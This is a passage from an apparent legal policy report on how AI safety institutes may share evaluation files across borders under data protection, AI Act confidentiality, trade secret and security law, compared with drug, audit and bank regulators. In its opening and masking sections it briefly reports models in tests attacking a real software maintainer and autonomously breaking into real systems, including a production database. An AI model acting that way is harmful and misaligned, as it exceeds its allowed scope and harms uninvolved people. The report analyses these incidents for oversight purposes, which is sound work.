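Other governments have good reason to want these transcripts. UK AISI replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. A foreign institute would have to read what the model wrote about the target to judge whether it had understood that the target was real.

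UK AISI could replace the name with "Maintainer A". But if the project's discussions are public, as they usually are for open-source software, a reader could search for a line of the code or a sentence from the exchange and find the name within minutes. Replacing the name would then fail the second condition in *EDPS v SRB*. To avoid this, the institute would have to remove the project's name, the code and the messages, and the recipient would have to rely on the institute's account of most of what happened.

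### Which law binds which institute

British law would govern UK AISI's decision to send those transcripts abroad. The institute, which is part of a government department, is subject to the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, which began as a near copy of the EU GDPR. National bodies in the EU, such as France's INESIA, come under the EU GDPR itself. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it comes under Regulation 2018/1725, a parallel law for EU institutions that the EDPS enforces. The Court noted in *EDPS v SRB* that the two EU laws define personal data in essentially the same way. Their transfer rules are also very similar.

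These laws regulate exports, so which one applies depends on where the file is sent from. If UK AISI sends a file to the AI Office, British law governs the transfer. If the AI Office then forwards the file to Washington, Regulation 2018/1725 applies. American law governs whether US CAISI may send a file to Brussels.

The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, which include national security. The Court reads this exclusion narrowly, and in a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points it confined the exclusion to state activities that are intended to safeguard national security or belong in the same category. A test of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice would not fall under the exclusion just because a body with "security" in its name ran it. INESIA might have a stronger case for some cyber tests, since the French government's secretariat for defence and national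 security helps steer it.

British law is more flexible because the Data Protection Act lets an organisation set aside most of the rules, including those on transfers, where this is required to safeguard national security. Regulation 2018/1725 has no comparable general exclusion, although EU institutions can restrict some individual rights to protect a member state's security. As a result, data protection law may restrict sharing a routine study more than sharing a test with direct military importance, though secrecy rules are likely to be much stricter for the test.

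### How one public authority can send personal data to another

INESIA can send personal data to UK AISI under the British adequacy decision. South Korea's decision covers public authorities too, with some exceptions. For a partner without such a decision, such as Singapore's institute, INESIA has three main options:

- **A binding instrument.** The two governments can conclude a treaty or another legally enforceable agreement between public authorities, under Article 46(2)(a) of the GDPR. It must give people enforceable rights and effective remedies, but the data protection authority does not have to authorise each transfer.
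- **An administrative arrangement.** The institutes can sign something less formal, such as a memorandum of understanding, under Article 46(3)(b). It must still include enforceable and effective rights, and the data protection authority must approve it. Securities regulators obtained the first approvals in 2019.
- **The public-interest exception.** The interest must be one that EU law or the sender's national law recognises, so under Article 49 a foreign government's wish to have the data is not enough.

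Regulation 2018/1725 gives the AI Office equivalent options, with the EDPS as the approving authority. Standard contractual clauses are also available in principle, but they give European courts jurisdiction over disputes, which a foreign government will rarely accept.

The public-interest exception suits emergencies. If INESIA found in a transcript that an agent had stolen a hospital administrator's password in Singapore, it could immediately send the authorities there the administrator's name and the relevant pages. But INESIA could not easily use the exception to justify sending every transcript each month. In 2018 guidance on the exceptions, the Board accepted that public-interest transfers need not be occasional, but said that each must be strictly necessary and that the exception must not become the rule.

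The requirement of enforceable rights is particularly difficult to meet for transfers to the United States. The Privacy Act of 1974, which regulates federal agencies' records about individuals, gives rights to American citizens and permanent residents. A 2016 law extended some of them to Europeans, but only for data transferred for law enforcement purposes. US CAISI could promise to answer requests from French study participants, but if it broke that promise, they might be unable to enforce it in an American court.

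The DPF does not solve this, because US CAISI cannot certify under it. Only organisations subject to the enforcement powers of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can join. Both bodies use these powers to make companies keep their promises to the public, not to supervise other federal agencies. The British extension of the DPF has the same limit.

Sending the file to a certified cloud provider that stores it for US CAISI would not help much either. CAISI would still decide how to use the data, and the provider's certification does not cover CAISI's conduct. The Review Court would not help much, because it hears complaints about the intelligence agencies and the French participants would need a remedy against CAISI.

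### What masking would achieve, and its cost

Most evaluation files would be almost as useful after careful masking. Nobody needs the testers' names to understand how a model broke into Zero Energy. In an uplift study, a foreign institute would want to know whether the group with access to the model had, by chance, contained more trained people. It could usually tell from broad categories such as "some university chemistry", without job titles or employers. It might miss that one unusually skilled participant produced most of the improvement, but the sender could check for this and report it.

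Finding the personal data may be harder. Anthropic had a comparable problem in 2026 when it searched its records for tests in which Claude models had entered real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

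*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a model reached a real company's production database in one of the first three incidents. An institute that overlooked the transcript of such an incident could unknowingly send customers' records abroad. Automated searches will probably improve, but so will the software that identifies people from the details that remain. The EDPB advises holders of anonymised data to reassess the risk of re-identification periodically.

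For simulated tests, masking would remove most of the data protection problem with little loss of evidence. It would work worst for incidents like the one with the software maintainer, where another government would mainly want to examine how the model treated a real person. Institutes that want to share those transcripts in full need an approved arrangement or a treaty. Masking names would not make it safe or lawful to send the unpatched vulnerabilities and the developer's secrets, which are the most dangerous and commercially valuable material in the file.

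## What other laws restrict the sharing of evaluation data?

Once an institute has masked the names in a typical evaluation file, the GDPR restricts little of what remains, but other laws restrict much more. Trade secret law and contracts protect what developers reveal to their testers, and security laws cover working attacks and unpatched flaws. Most of these protections benefit a particular company or government, which can waive them, though one file may need several waivers.

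The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems and the general-purpose models behind many of them, has its own adequacy clause, which covers confidential information instead of personal data.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Paragraph 1 of the EU AI Act's *Article 78* imposes confidentiality duties on the European Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI products and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets (including source code), public and national security, inspections, legal proceedings and classified information. An unpatched software flaw can therefore be confidential even if it is not a trade secret.

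Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must secure it well and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This is hard to reconcile with the Network's advice to keep full logs so that others can interpret a result later. If a foreign institute asked the AI Office for transcripts two years after a test, the Office might already have had to delete them.

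Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Before disclosing it, the holder must consult the authority that supplied it and the organisation using the AI system. This duty applies only to certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, and only if disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. A frontier model evaluation would rarely meet these conditions. Consultation is also weaker than originator consent, under which a recipient may not pass on or reuse information without the supplier's agreement. Paragraph 3 does not prevent the holder from disclosing the information if the supplying authority objects.

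Article 78(4) of the Act preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. An official might rely on it to warn the UK government of an attack in progress. But it is a weak basis for sending whole files outside the EU, because it creates no new right to share them and *Recital 167*, which explains Article 78, mentions only cooperation at EU and national level.

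That leaves paragraph 5, which allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have concluded a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality".

### How this differs from GDPR adequacy

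The word "adequate" invites a comparison with the GDPR, but the two mechanisms have little else in common.

| | GDPR adequacy decision | Article 78(5) arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | People, through data about them | Commercial and official secrets |
| What must be adequate | A country's law, courts and regulators | The confidentiality that the arrangement guarantees |
| Who decides | The Commission, after an opinion from the data protection authorities and a member state vote | The Commission or a member state, together with the foreign side |
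| Review | At least every four years; the Court of Justice can annul it | None laid down in the Article |
| Effect | Any sender may transfer data within its scope | The parties may exchange information where necessary |

Article 78 does not list criteria for adequate confidentiality. A careful negotiator would presumably look at security clearances, computer systems, penalties for leaks and freedom-of-information law. It is less clear whether the negotiator would also have to examine the recipient country's intelligence services, as the Schrems II test requires for personal data. There is a good argument that they would, because an arrangement could hardly "guarantee" confidentiality if another agency could demand the file. But nobody has to publish an assessment of this, and no committee or independent board has to give an opinion.

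Older case law might let developers contest the sharing of their data. In *SEP v Commission*, a 1994 competition case, a Dutch electricity company feared that its contract with a gas supplier would reach the Dutch government, which had a stake in a rival supplier. The Court of Justice held that when a company raises a serious objection of this kind, the Commission must give a reasoned decision that the company can challenge before the Commission sends the document to the national authority. OpenAI could make the same argument if the AI Office proposed to send the company's secrets to a government that was funding a competitor.

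### Could a safety institute use the clause?

As of December 2026, no arrangement under Article 78(5) is publicly known. One could exist, since the Article does not require such arrangements to be published.

The Act does not define "regulatory authorities", so it is unclear whether a confidentiality arrangement with US CAISI or UK AISI would qualify. US CAISI does not appear to be a regulatory authority. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), NIST describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the federal government for testing and research, and says that its findings drive voluntary improvements. The centre does not license models or issue fines. UK AISI also works by agreement with developers. *Looking ahead* (2025), on cooperation between UK AISI and the AI Office, treats this as an institutional difference between them,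 since the AI Office is a regulator and UK AISI deals with companies' proprietary information.

The Commission could read the term broadly to include any public body that helps a government oversee AI. It could also make the arrangement with a parent department, since the US Department of Commerce, for example, regulates exports. A developer that did not want the Commission to share its secrets abroad could challenge either approach. Amending paragraph 5 to cover public bodies that test AI models would be safer.

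EU lawmakers left Article 78 unchanged when they amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The amendments give the AI Office new powers, including on-site inspections, over AI systems that run on a model from the same company. Under a new Article 75a(8), information collected with those powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. Sending it to the US government for American national security work would be hard to fit within that limit. The limit does not cover information collected under the AI Office's separate powers over models.

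### How the AI Office gets its material

Unlike its American and British counterparts, the AI Office doesn't have to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. It has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It has been able to use its main investigative powers since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

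*Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that a developer must keep under the Act, and any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose and legal basis of its request, and can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If that information is not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Neither article changed in July 2026.

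The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for access, allows it to extend to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company can't see how officials are testing its model.

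The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. They must follow Article 78 and maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss them if they fail to protect secrets. In theory this might bring British testers into a European evaluation without an arrangement under paragraph 5. But the Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months, which could count against UK AISI's staff. The experts would also be working for the Commission and could not pass the evaluation data to their own government.

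The same regulation lets named outside lawyers and technical experts read unredacted documents on a developer's behalf. This applies when the Commission intends to fine the developer and the developer needs to see evidence that contains another company's secrets. The lawyers and experts can sometimes read the documents only on the Commission's premises, and they may not show them to the developer. The regulation has no similar procedure for foreign authorities.

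The AI Office should receive much of its material without an investigation, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Some developers have accepted only part of the Code. xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

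Signatories promise to give the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. The report must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with descriptions of the tasks, the scoring and how testers drew out the model's abilities;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
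- any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- outside evaluators' reports, so far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

Five samples would cover nearly half of a test with 12 runs, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, but very little of a test with 10,000 questions.

Measure 7.7 of the Code requires developers to submit this report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to them, so a developer can't redact a passage just because it is commercially valuable. If the AI Office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit most of the report up to 15 business days late. Updates are due within five business days of being confirmed. Developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

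The exception for national security could matter a great deal to American developers. If one of them tested a model with US CAISI in a classified facility, American law could forbid it to share the results with the EU's AI Office. The office would then receive a redacted report, even though EU law had given it all the powers it needed.

The Code has a separate procedure for serious incidents. A developer must normally make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer may redact these reports as far as other EU law requires.

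The AI Office could eventually hold one of the most complete collections of developers' secrets in the Network, and Article 78 covers all of it. To send any of it to the American or British institute, the Commission would need either the developer's consent or both a confidentiality arrangement and a broad reading of "regulatory authorities". Consent would resolve the issue of commercial secrets, but the Commission would still have to judge whether the transfer endangered public security.

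### The United States

US CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By the time it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards.

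According to NIST's announcement, evaluators from across the US government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. The announcement gives no detail about secrecy terms or foreign partners. A foreign institute that sent its own file to US CAISI for comparison would want to know whether those evaluators and experts could also read it.

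**Trade secrets.** The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information unless the law authorises it. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The Act protects a company's processes and operations as well as its trade secrets, so it could cover how OpenAI removes a model's safeguards for a test. Under *Chrysler v. Brown*, a 1979 Supreme Court case, the authorisation must come from a statute or a regulation properly based on one, not from an agency's ordinary internal rules. A memorandum between US CAISI and UK AISI would therefore probably not be enough. The simplest solution would be to get the developer's written consent.

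**Freedom of information.** The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request an agency's documents. It doesn't stop the agency from sending them abroad, so it is more of a concern for governments that send files to Washington. US CAISI could refuse to release a classified British transcript, or one containing confidential commercial information, but it might not be able to rely on the exemption for internal government discussions. A federal appeals court held in *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017) that this exemption did not cover the FBI's requests for help from foreign governments, because they were not communications within or between American agencies.

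Since 2022, US export controls under the Export Administration Regulations have covered some technology for developing "intrusion software", which is designed to defeat a computer's protections. Zero Energy's transcripts might contain such technology, because the models built their own attack tools. Even showing it to a foreign official in Washington can count as an export. Broad licence exceptions make sharing with friendly governments easier, and the controls exempt published information and the reporting of a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it. The exemption for reporting vulnerabilities would help US CAISI tell a foreign software maker about a flaw, but would be less useful for sending an attack transcript to another institute to study.

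**Classification.** The government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls if disclosure could damage national security. An agency that received classified information from another usually needs the originator's consent to give it to a foreign state. For example, if US CAISI's file included a contribution from the NSA, US CAISI could not decide alone to send that part to Tokyo. The Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear weapons information even more tightly, treating weapon design data as restricted from the moment it exists. The government reads the Act as applying no matter who produced the data, so a transcript in which a model worked out part of a design could be restricted even if no official contributed to it.

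To share a full file, the United States would need either the developer's permission or a new legal authorisation, as well as approval from every agency whose classified material it contained. Congress could give US CAISI express authority to share confidential information with named foreign institutes. The Trade Secrets Act would then no longer prevent sharing, but the centre might still have promised the developer not to use that authority.

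### The United Kingdom

British law protects what developers tell UK AISI mainly through contract and the duty of confidence, a rule developed by judges. Someone who receives information in circumstances that make its confidentiality clear may not use or disclose it without permission, even if nobody signed anything. If UK AISI sent OpenAI's safeguard design to Canada without consent, OpenAI could ask a court for an injunction or damages. The government might argue that the public interest justified disclosure, and it could well win if a foreign hospital were in immediate danger. But it would have to make that argument afresh for each transfer, so it could not rely on it for routine exchanges.

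The National Security Act 2023 gives officials another reason to get permission before sharing evaluation data. Under the Act, disclosing a trade secret to benefit a foreign power is an offence unless someone entitled to authorise the disclosure has done so. Parliament aimed the offence at spies, and a prosecution over an official exchange with an ally is very unlikely, but few civil servants would want to take the risk.

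The Official Secrets Act 1989 prohibits damaging disclosures about defence, intelligence and international relations, but only if they are made without lawful authority. A civil servant who sends a file abroad as part of their official duties has that authority, so the government can approve the transfer without changing the law. The Act also gives some protection to confidential information that Britain has received from other states.

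British freedom-of-information law offers foreign senders similar reassurance. Public bodies need not release information if doing so would be an actionable breach of confidence. Information from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has an absolute exemption. This includes material from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and helped to review Zero Energy's architecture. Confidential information from another state is also exempt, although officials must weigh the public interest in releasing it.

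Britain has a memorandum of understanding with Australia, another member of the Network. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information and expertise on new AI capabilities and risks, and on good testing practice. Such a memorandum is usually a political commitment. It can show UK AISI's staff that ministers want them to share, but it can't release them from a promise to a developer.

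### Do developers claim too much secrecy?

Since so much depends on the developer's consent, it matters what developers regard as secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that the legal definition of a trade secret can cover almost any information that a company keeps secret and that is commercially valuable because it is secret. This could include a testing method, a list of failed approaches, or the mere fact that a model has acquired a certain ability, all of which an evaluation file contains.

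Hattingh was writing about public safety documents under four draft US state laws, which let developers redact whatever they thought necessary to protect trade secrets and gave the state no procedure to contest a redaction. Often it isn't clear whether something is a trade secret until a court decides, so a company that wants to withhold an embarrassing result has good reason to claim that it is one. Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception and a procedure for an attorney general to challenge doubtful claims.

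Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* similarly argues that Article 78 lets a company delay regulators simply by asserting confidentiality. Gauci relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case in which the Court of Justice held that a company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason for refusing to explain an automated credit assessment, and that an authority or court had to weigh the competing interests. Gauci wants companies to justify secrecy claims within 30 days and regulators to have secure facilities for inspecting the material.

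The criticism of Article 78 goes too far, at least for frontier models. Gauci quotes a rule that confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement, but Article 78 contains no such sentence. The Article also gives developers no right to refuse a request. "Strictly necessary" limits what authorities may ask for, and Article 78 then governs how they handle the information they receive. The July 2026 regulation also meets some of Gauci's demands. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify secrecy document by document, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so. Excessive confidentiality claims are therefore a bigger problem for a foreign institute that later seeks the file than for the Commission, because the institute has no comparable power to challenge them.

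Developers can reply, with good reason, that a leak could end voluntary access, as Thurnherr also warned. If a competitor obtained a method for removing a model's safeguards through a third government, the developer might share less with every institute, leaving the public less informed than before.

Developers already set cautious terms for outside testers, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compared in late 2025. OpenAI required non-disclosure agreements for pre-release testing and had to approve what testers published about it. After release, testers could publish independent work on the public model without permission. Anthropic and xAI allowed publication after a company review, while Google DeepMind did not name its testers. The index lists the American and British institutes among OpenAI's testers but describes only the general terms for outside testers, so governments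 may have negotiated different ones.

OpenAI's distinction between the periods before and after release is sensible, and much narrower than a claim that everything is secret. The reply about leaks is strongest for information that only one government holds. If OpenAI has given the UK and US governments the same description of its safeguards, letting their two institutes discuss it adds little risk, but sending it to eight more governments adds a lot. The threat to withdraw is weaker in the EU, because a developer that refuses a lawful request there faces a fine.

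Governments should be careful about what they promise in the meantime. Hattingh cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data supplied under an earlier promise of secrecy could be a taking of property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. Monsanto had no such claim over data it supplied after the law had changed. By the same reasoning, a promise that only federal officials will see a developer's secrets could limit the government's ability to share them for as long as it holds them. A developer would have a weaker case against a confidential transfer than against publication, because the secret would keep most of its value. The next agreement can also name the foreign institutes that may receive the material.

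### Which law blocks which part of the file

UK AISI holds the example file, so British law applies first. The third column shows the additional legal restrictions that would apply if the American or European institute held the same material.

| Part of the file | What stops UK AISI | Added in Washington or Brussels | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores and costs | The developer's terms before release; little afterwards | Article 78, if the AI Office ran the test under its powers | The developer, for commercial secrets |
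| 2. Tasks with solutions | Security concerns; perhaps the contract with SpecterOps, which helped to build the range | US export controls on attack technology | The government, and any contractor with rights |
| 3. Full agent transcripts | The developer's terms, security concerns and sometimes data protection | Trade Secrets Act and export controls; Article 78 | The developer and the government together |
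| 4. Undisclosed software vulnerabilities | Official secrecy | US classification; Article 78 | The government |
| 5. Data on testers and study participants | Data protection law | The EU's own data protection rules | Nobody alone; it needs masking or a lawful transfer route |
| 6. The developer's confidential information | Contract and the duty of confidence | Trade Secrets Act; Article 78 | The developer |

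Privacy law is the main obstacle for only one of the six parts of the evaluation data. The scores and the confidential information could be shared if the developer consented, and the British government could decide for itself whether to share the vulnerabilities and most of the task package.

The transcripts are the hardest to release because a single one can contain several kinds of secret. On one page, GPT-6.2 Astra might reveal something about its training in its reasoning, exploit a flaw that Microsoft has not yet fixed, and copy a line from a security tool owned by SpecterOps. Either OpenAI or the Cabinet Office could refuse to share the page even if the other agreed.

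## Where do regulators already share confidential files after an equivalence test?

Drug regulators once had a similar problem with company secrets. Until 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not give its European counterparts the trade secrets in its factory inspection reports unless the company agreed. It can now send them complete reports, because US law lets it share trade secrets with a foreign agency once it has decided that the agency can protect them, without asking the company's permission for each file.

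A finding of confidentiality equivalence means that a foreign authority keeps official and commercial secrets as well as one's own does. European bodies make similar findings about the foreign authorities that oversee auditors and banks. Unlike GDPR adequacy decisions, these findings concern secrets rather than personal data, and they usually cover one named authority rather than a country's whole legal system.

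### Medicines

In 2012, Congress allowed the FDA to give trade secrets to foreign governments. Under the statute, which appears in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the agency must first certify that the foreign government has "the authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secret information from disclosure". The US health secretary may delegate this decision only to the FDA's Commissioner. "Authority" refers to the foreign government's laws and "demonstrated ability" presumably to its record, but the statute does not list criteria or require the FDA to publish its reasons.

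The foreign government must also promise in writing to keep the information from the public, unless the company permits disclosure or the US government declares a relevant public health emergency. Even then, the FDA may share trade secrets in only two situations. It may share information about a factory inspection if the foreign government has the power to obtain that information itself and will use it only for civil regulation. It may share other trade secrets for an investigation, or to alert the foreign government that one may be needed, if a drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

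In August 2017, the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Commission signed commitments under this law. EMA's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) called this a milestone in the mutual recognition of inspections, under which each side relies on the other's inspections of drug factories instead of repeating them. FDAnews' *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information* (2017) reported that the EU bodies had been sending the FDA unredacted reports since 2003. The EU bodies therefore shared unredacted reports for 14 years before the FDA did the same.

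The FDA publishes the EU's commitments, which address several concerns that UK AISI would have about its own file. EMA and the Commission's health department must tell the FDA promptly about any attempt by a court or parliament to obtain the reports, as far as the court or parliament allows. They must also report any change in EU law that would affect their ability to keep these commitments. They may pass trade secrets to a national medicines agency only if that agency has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. This condition was easy to miss, and *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) had to be updated after the FDA clarified that it must sign with each EU country first.

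The promise is limited in two ways. The EU bodies can refuse a public request for the reports only where an exception in EU transparency law, as the Court of Justice interprets it, allows them to. The commitments also create no rights or obligations under international law, so if EMA leaked a report, neither the FDA nor the company could sue it for breaking them. The FDA could stop sending reports, though, and according to the text a disclosure could seriously jeopardise cooperation.

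Congress gave firmer protection to information that foreign governments send to the FDA. The 2012 law lets the FDA refuse freedom-of-information requests for certain drug information that a foreign government has supplied voluntarily, on condition of secrecy and under a written agreement. The protection lasts for the period set in the agreement, or 36 months if the agreement sets none, and it does not let the FDA withhold information from Congress or defy a court order. US CAISI has no such provision for the files it receives, although *Lucaj v. FBI* suggests that it would benefit from one.

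The FDA has since applied the same test to others. Its *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment* to Britain's Veterinary Medicines Directorate, for example, records that the Commissioner has certified that agency too. By July 2019, the FDA had also recognised the inspectorates of every EU member state for human medicines. The amount of confidential material exchanged is harder to judge, because the commitments do not require either side to publish figures.

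### Auditors' working papers

The audit regime arose from a conflict between US and EU law. An auditor's working papers are the notes and evidence behind its opinion on a company's accounts, and they can include the client's contracts, costs and plans. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors abroad. EU law stopped European audit firms from handing over their papers. In 2009, the accountancy body ACCA's *Audit working papers* told auditors to refuse PCAOB requests, and cited a letter asking the PCAOB not to punish them for refusing.

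Article 47 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006) lets a member state allow its audit regulator to send working papers abroad if the European Commission has declared the foreign regulator "adequate" and the two regulators have agreed reciprocal working arrangements. The Commission must base its criteria on the secrecy and cooperation rules that apply between EU audit regulators, or on "essentially equivalent functional results". This wording resembles the GDPR standard, but the Commission applies it to a single regulator and a single kind of document.

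Even after an adequacy finding, the foreign regulator must justify each request. Except in special cases, the papers go through the home regulator rather than straight from the audit firm. Current and former staff of the foreign regulator must be bound by professional secrecy. They may use the papers only to oversee and investigate auditors, and the arrangement must protect the audited company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property. The home regulator can refuse a request that would harm the country's sovereignty, security or public order.

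The Commission first found the American authorities adequate in 2010 and has renewed the finding three times, always with an expiry date. The latest renewal, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1297* (2022), runs until 31 July 2028 and covers both the PCAOB and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it. The reasoning takes up a few paragraphs. American law forbids and punishes leaks by the two bodies' staff and allows both bodies to send equivalent documents to Europe, and a committee of EU audit regulators found that the legal framework had not fundamentally changed since the last decision. The Commission needed more than two hundred paragraphs for Brazil's data protection law. The audit decision is shorter because the Commission examined only two institutions and did not have to assess American intelligence services.

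*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1992* (2025) did the same for the United Kingdom's Financial Reporting Council, but without an expiry date. The UK had already recognised the authorities of every member state. The Commission can review and repeal either finding at any time.

An adequacy finding allows sharing but does not oblige anyone to share. The PCAOB lists cooperative arrangements in 30 jurisdictions, including 18 of the 27 EU member states. Four of those member states (Cyprus, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia) joined only in 2025, fifteen years after the first finding. Regulators do use the regime, however. The PCAOB has inspected firms in more than 50 jurisdictions outside the United States, often together with the local regulator. All eight other countries that belong to the AI Network in their own right, except Kenya, are on the PCAOB's list of arrangements.

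European governments had a strong incentive to cooperate. Belgium's financial markets authority warned that a new American law would suspend trading in a foreign company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditors for three years (FSMA, 2020). Congress was targeting China, but the law could have hurt Belgian companies too. Belgium signed an agreement with the PCAOB in April 2021, and the PCAOB (2021) announced that it could now inspect all the registered European firms that audited companies listed in the United States. China signed one in August 2022, and that December the PCAOB said it had obtained full access there for the first time.

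In its 2022 decision, the Commission says the ultimate objective is mutual reliance, with each side trusting the other's inspections, so that transfers of working papers become the exception. Some national regulators have partly achieved this by dividing up an inspection with the PCAOB. Safety institutes could do the same, but they would first have to trust each other's tests, and the Network's open questions about methods suggest that they do not yet.

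### The personal data in the audit files

Working papers name auditors and their clients' employees, so the audit regulators also needed a legal basis under the GDPR. The EDPS (2022) pointed out that an audit adequacy decision cannot provide one. The United States had no GDPR adequacy decision at the time, so the regulators needed either a binding instrument or an approved administrative arrangement. INESIA would need the same for regular transfers to Singapore's institute.

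The PCAOB's cooperation agreement with the French audit regulator, for example, expired in 2019, and the two regulators renewed it only in 2021, alongside a new agreement on personal data (PCAOB, 2021). The European Data Protection Board had approved the draft of the data agreement in February 2021 and suggested that other countries could use it as a model (*Stellungnahme 05/2021 zum Entwurf einer Verwaltungsvereinbarung über die Übermittlung personenbezogener Daten*, 2021). Belgium followed that model within weeks.

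The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision n° 03/2021 of 7 April 2021* (2021) sets out the terms for sharing data with the PCAOB. The PCAOB may use the data only to oversee auditors, and the Belgian regulator may not send it sensitive data, such as health records. The PCAOB must report a data breach within 24 hours if feasible. A person with a complaint can go to either regulator, then to a hearing officer at the PCAOB, and then to a separate reviewer. Both are independent of the PCAOB's other staff, and their decisions bind the PCAOB. The complainant can also sue in Belgium.

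The PCAOB can transfer data onward without the Belgian regulator's consent. It may share the data only with bodies on an agreed list and must first ask for written consent. If the regulator does not consent within ten days, the PCAOB must consult it and consider its objections, but may then go ahead after giving notice. The Belgian regulator can respond by suspending further transfers to the PCAOB, but this does not protect data already sent. The PCAOB does not need to seek consent to share data with the SEC. These terms fit poorly with the Commission's later decision, which required member states to ensure that American authorities would not pass personal data on without prior agreement.

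Outsiders can check only part of the arrangement. An internal PCAOB office reviews compliance when the Belgian regulator asks, but the PCAOB's own board must approve the release of the summary. The Belgian audit regulator (CTR-CSR) published the *Annexes to the Agreement between the College van toezicht op de bedrijfsrevisoren* (2021), but the annex on the PCAOB's computer security contains only the word "confidential". Withholding those details is reasonable because they could help an attacker. The French and Belgian data protection authorities can also suspend transfers if the safeguards stop working, so the complainants do not depend entirely on the PCAOB to supervise itself.

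### Bank supervisors

Large banks operate in many countries, and each bank's supervisors meet in a standing group called a supervisory college. A supervisor from outside the EU can take part only if all the EU supervisors involved consider its secrecy rules equivalent to the EU's. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, assesses foreign supervisors and publishes the results so that EU supervisors don't each have to do the same research. The EBA's *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022) also apply these equivalence findings to bilateral cooperation agreements.

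The EBA looks for four things in the rules that apply to the foreign supervisor:

- a concept of confidential information;
- a duty of professional secrecy;
- limits on how the supervisor may use the information;
- limits on disclosing it to others.

It also records the penalties for leaks. Each authority has a row in a table, with references to the relevant laws, staff handbooks or court rulings, and the word "Equivalent" at the end. The guidelines do not give the EBA's reasoning or explain how it weighed a weak rule against a strong one. They also contain no procedure for suspending an authority after a leak, although each EU supervisor can decide whether to follow the guidelines and has to say so if it does not.

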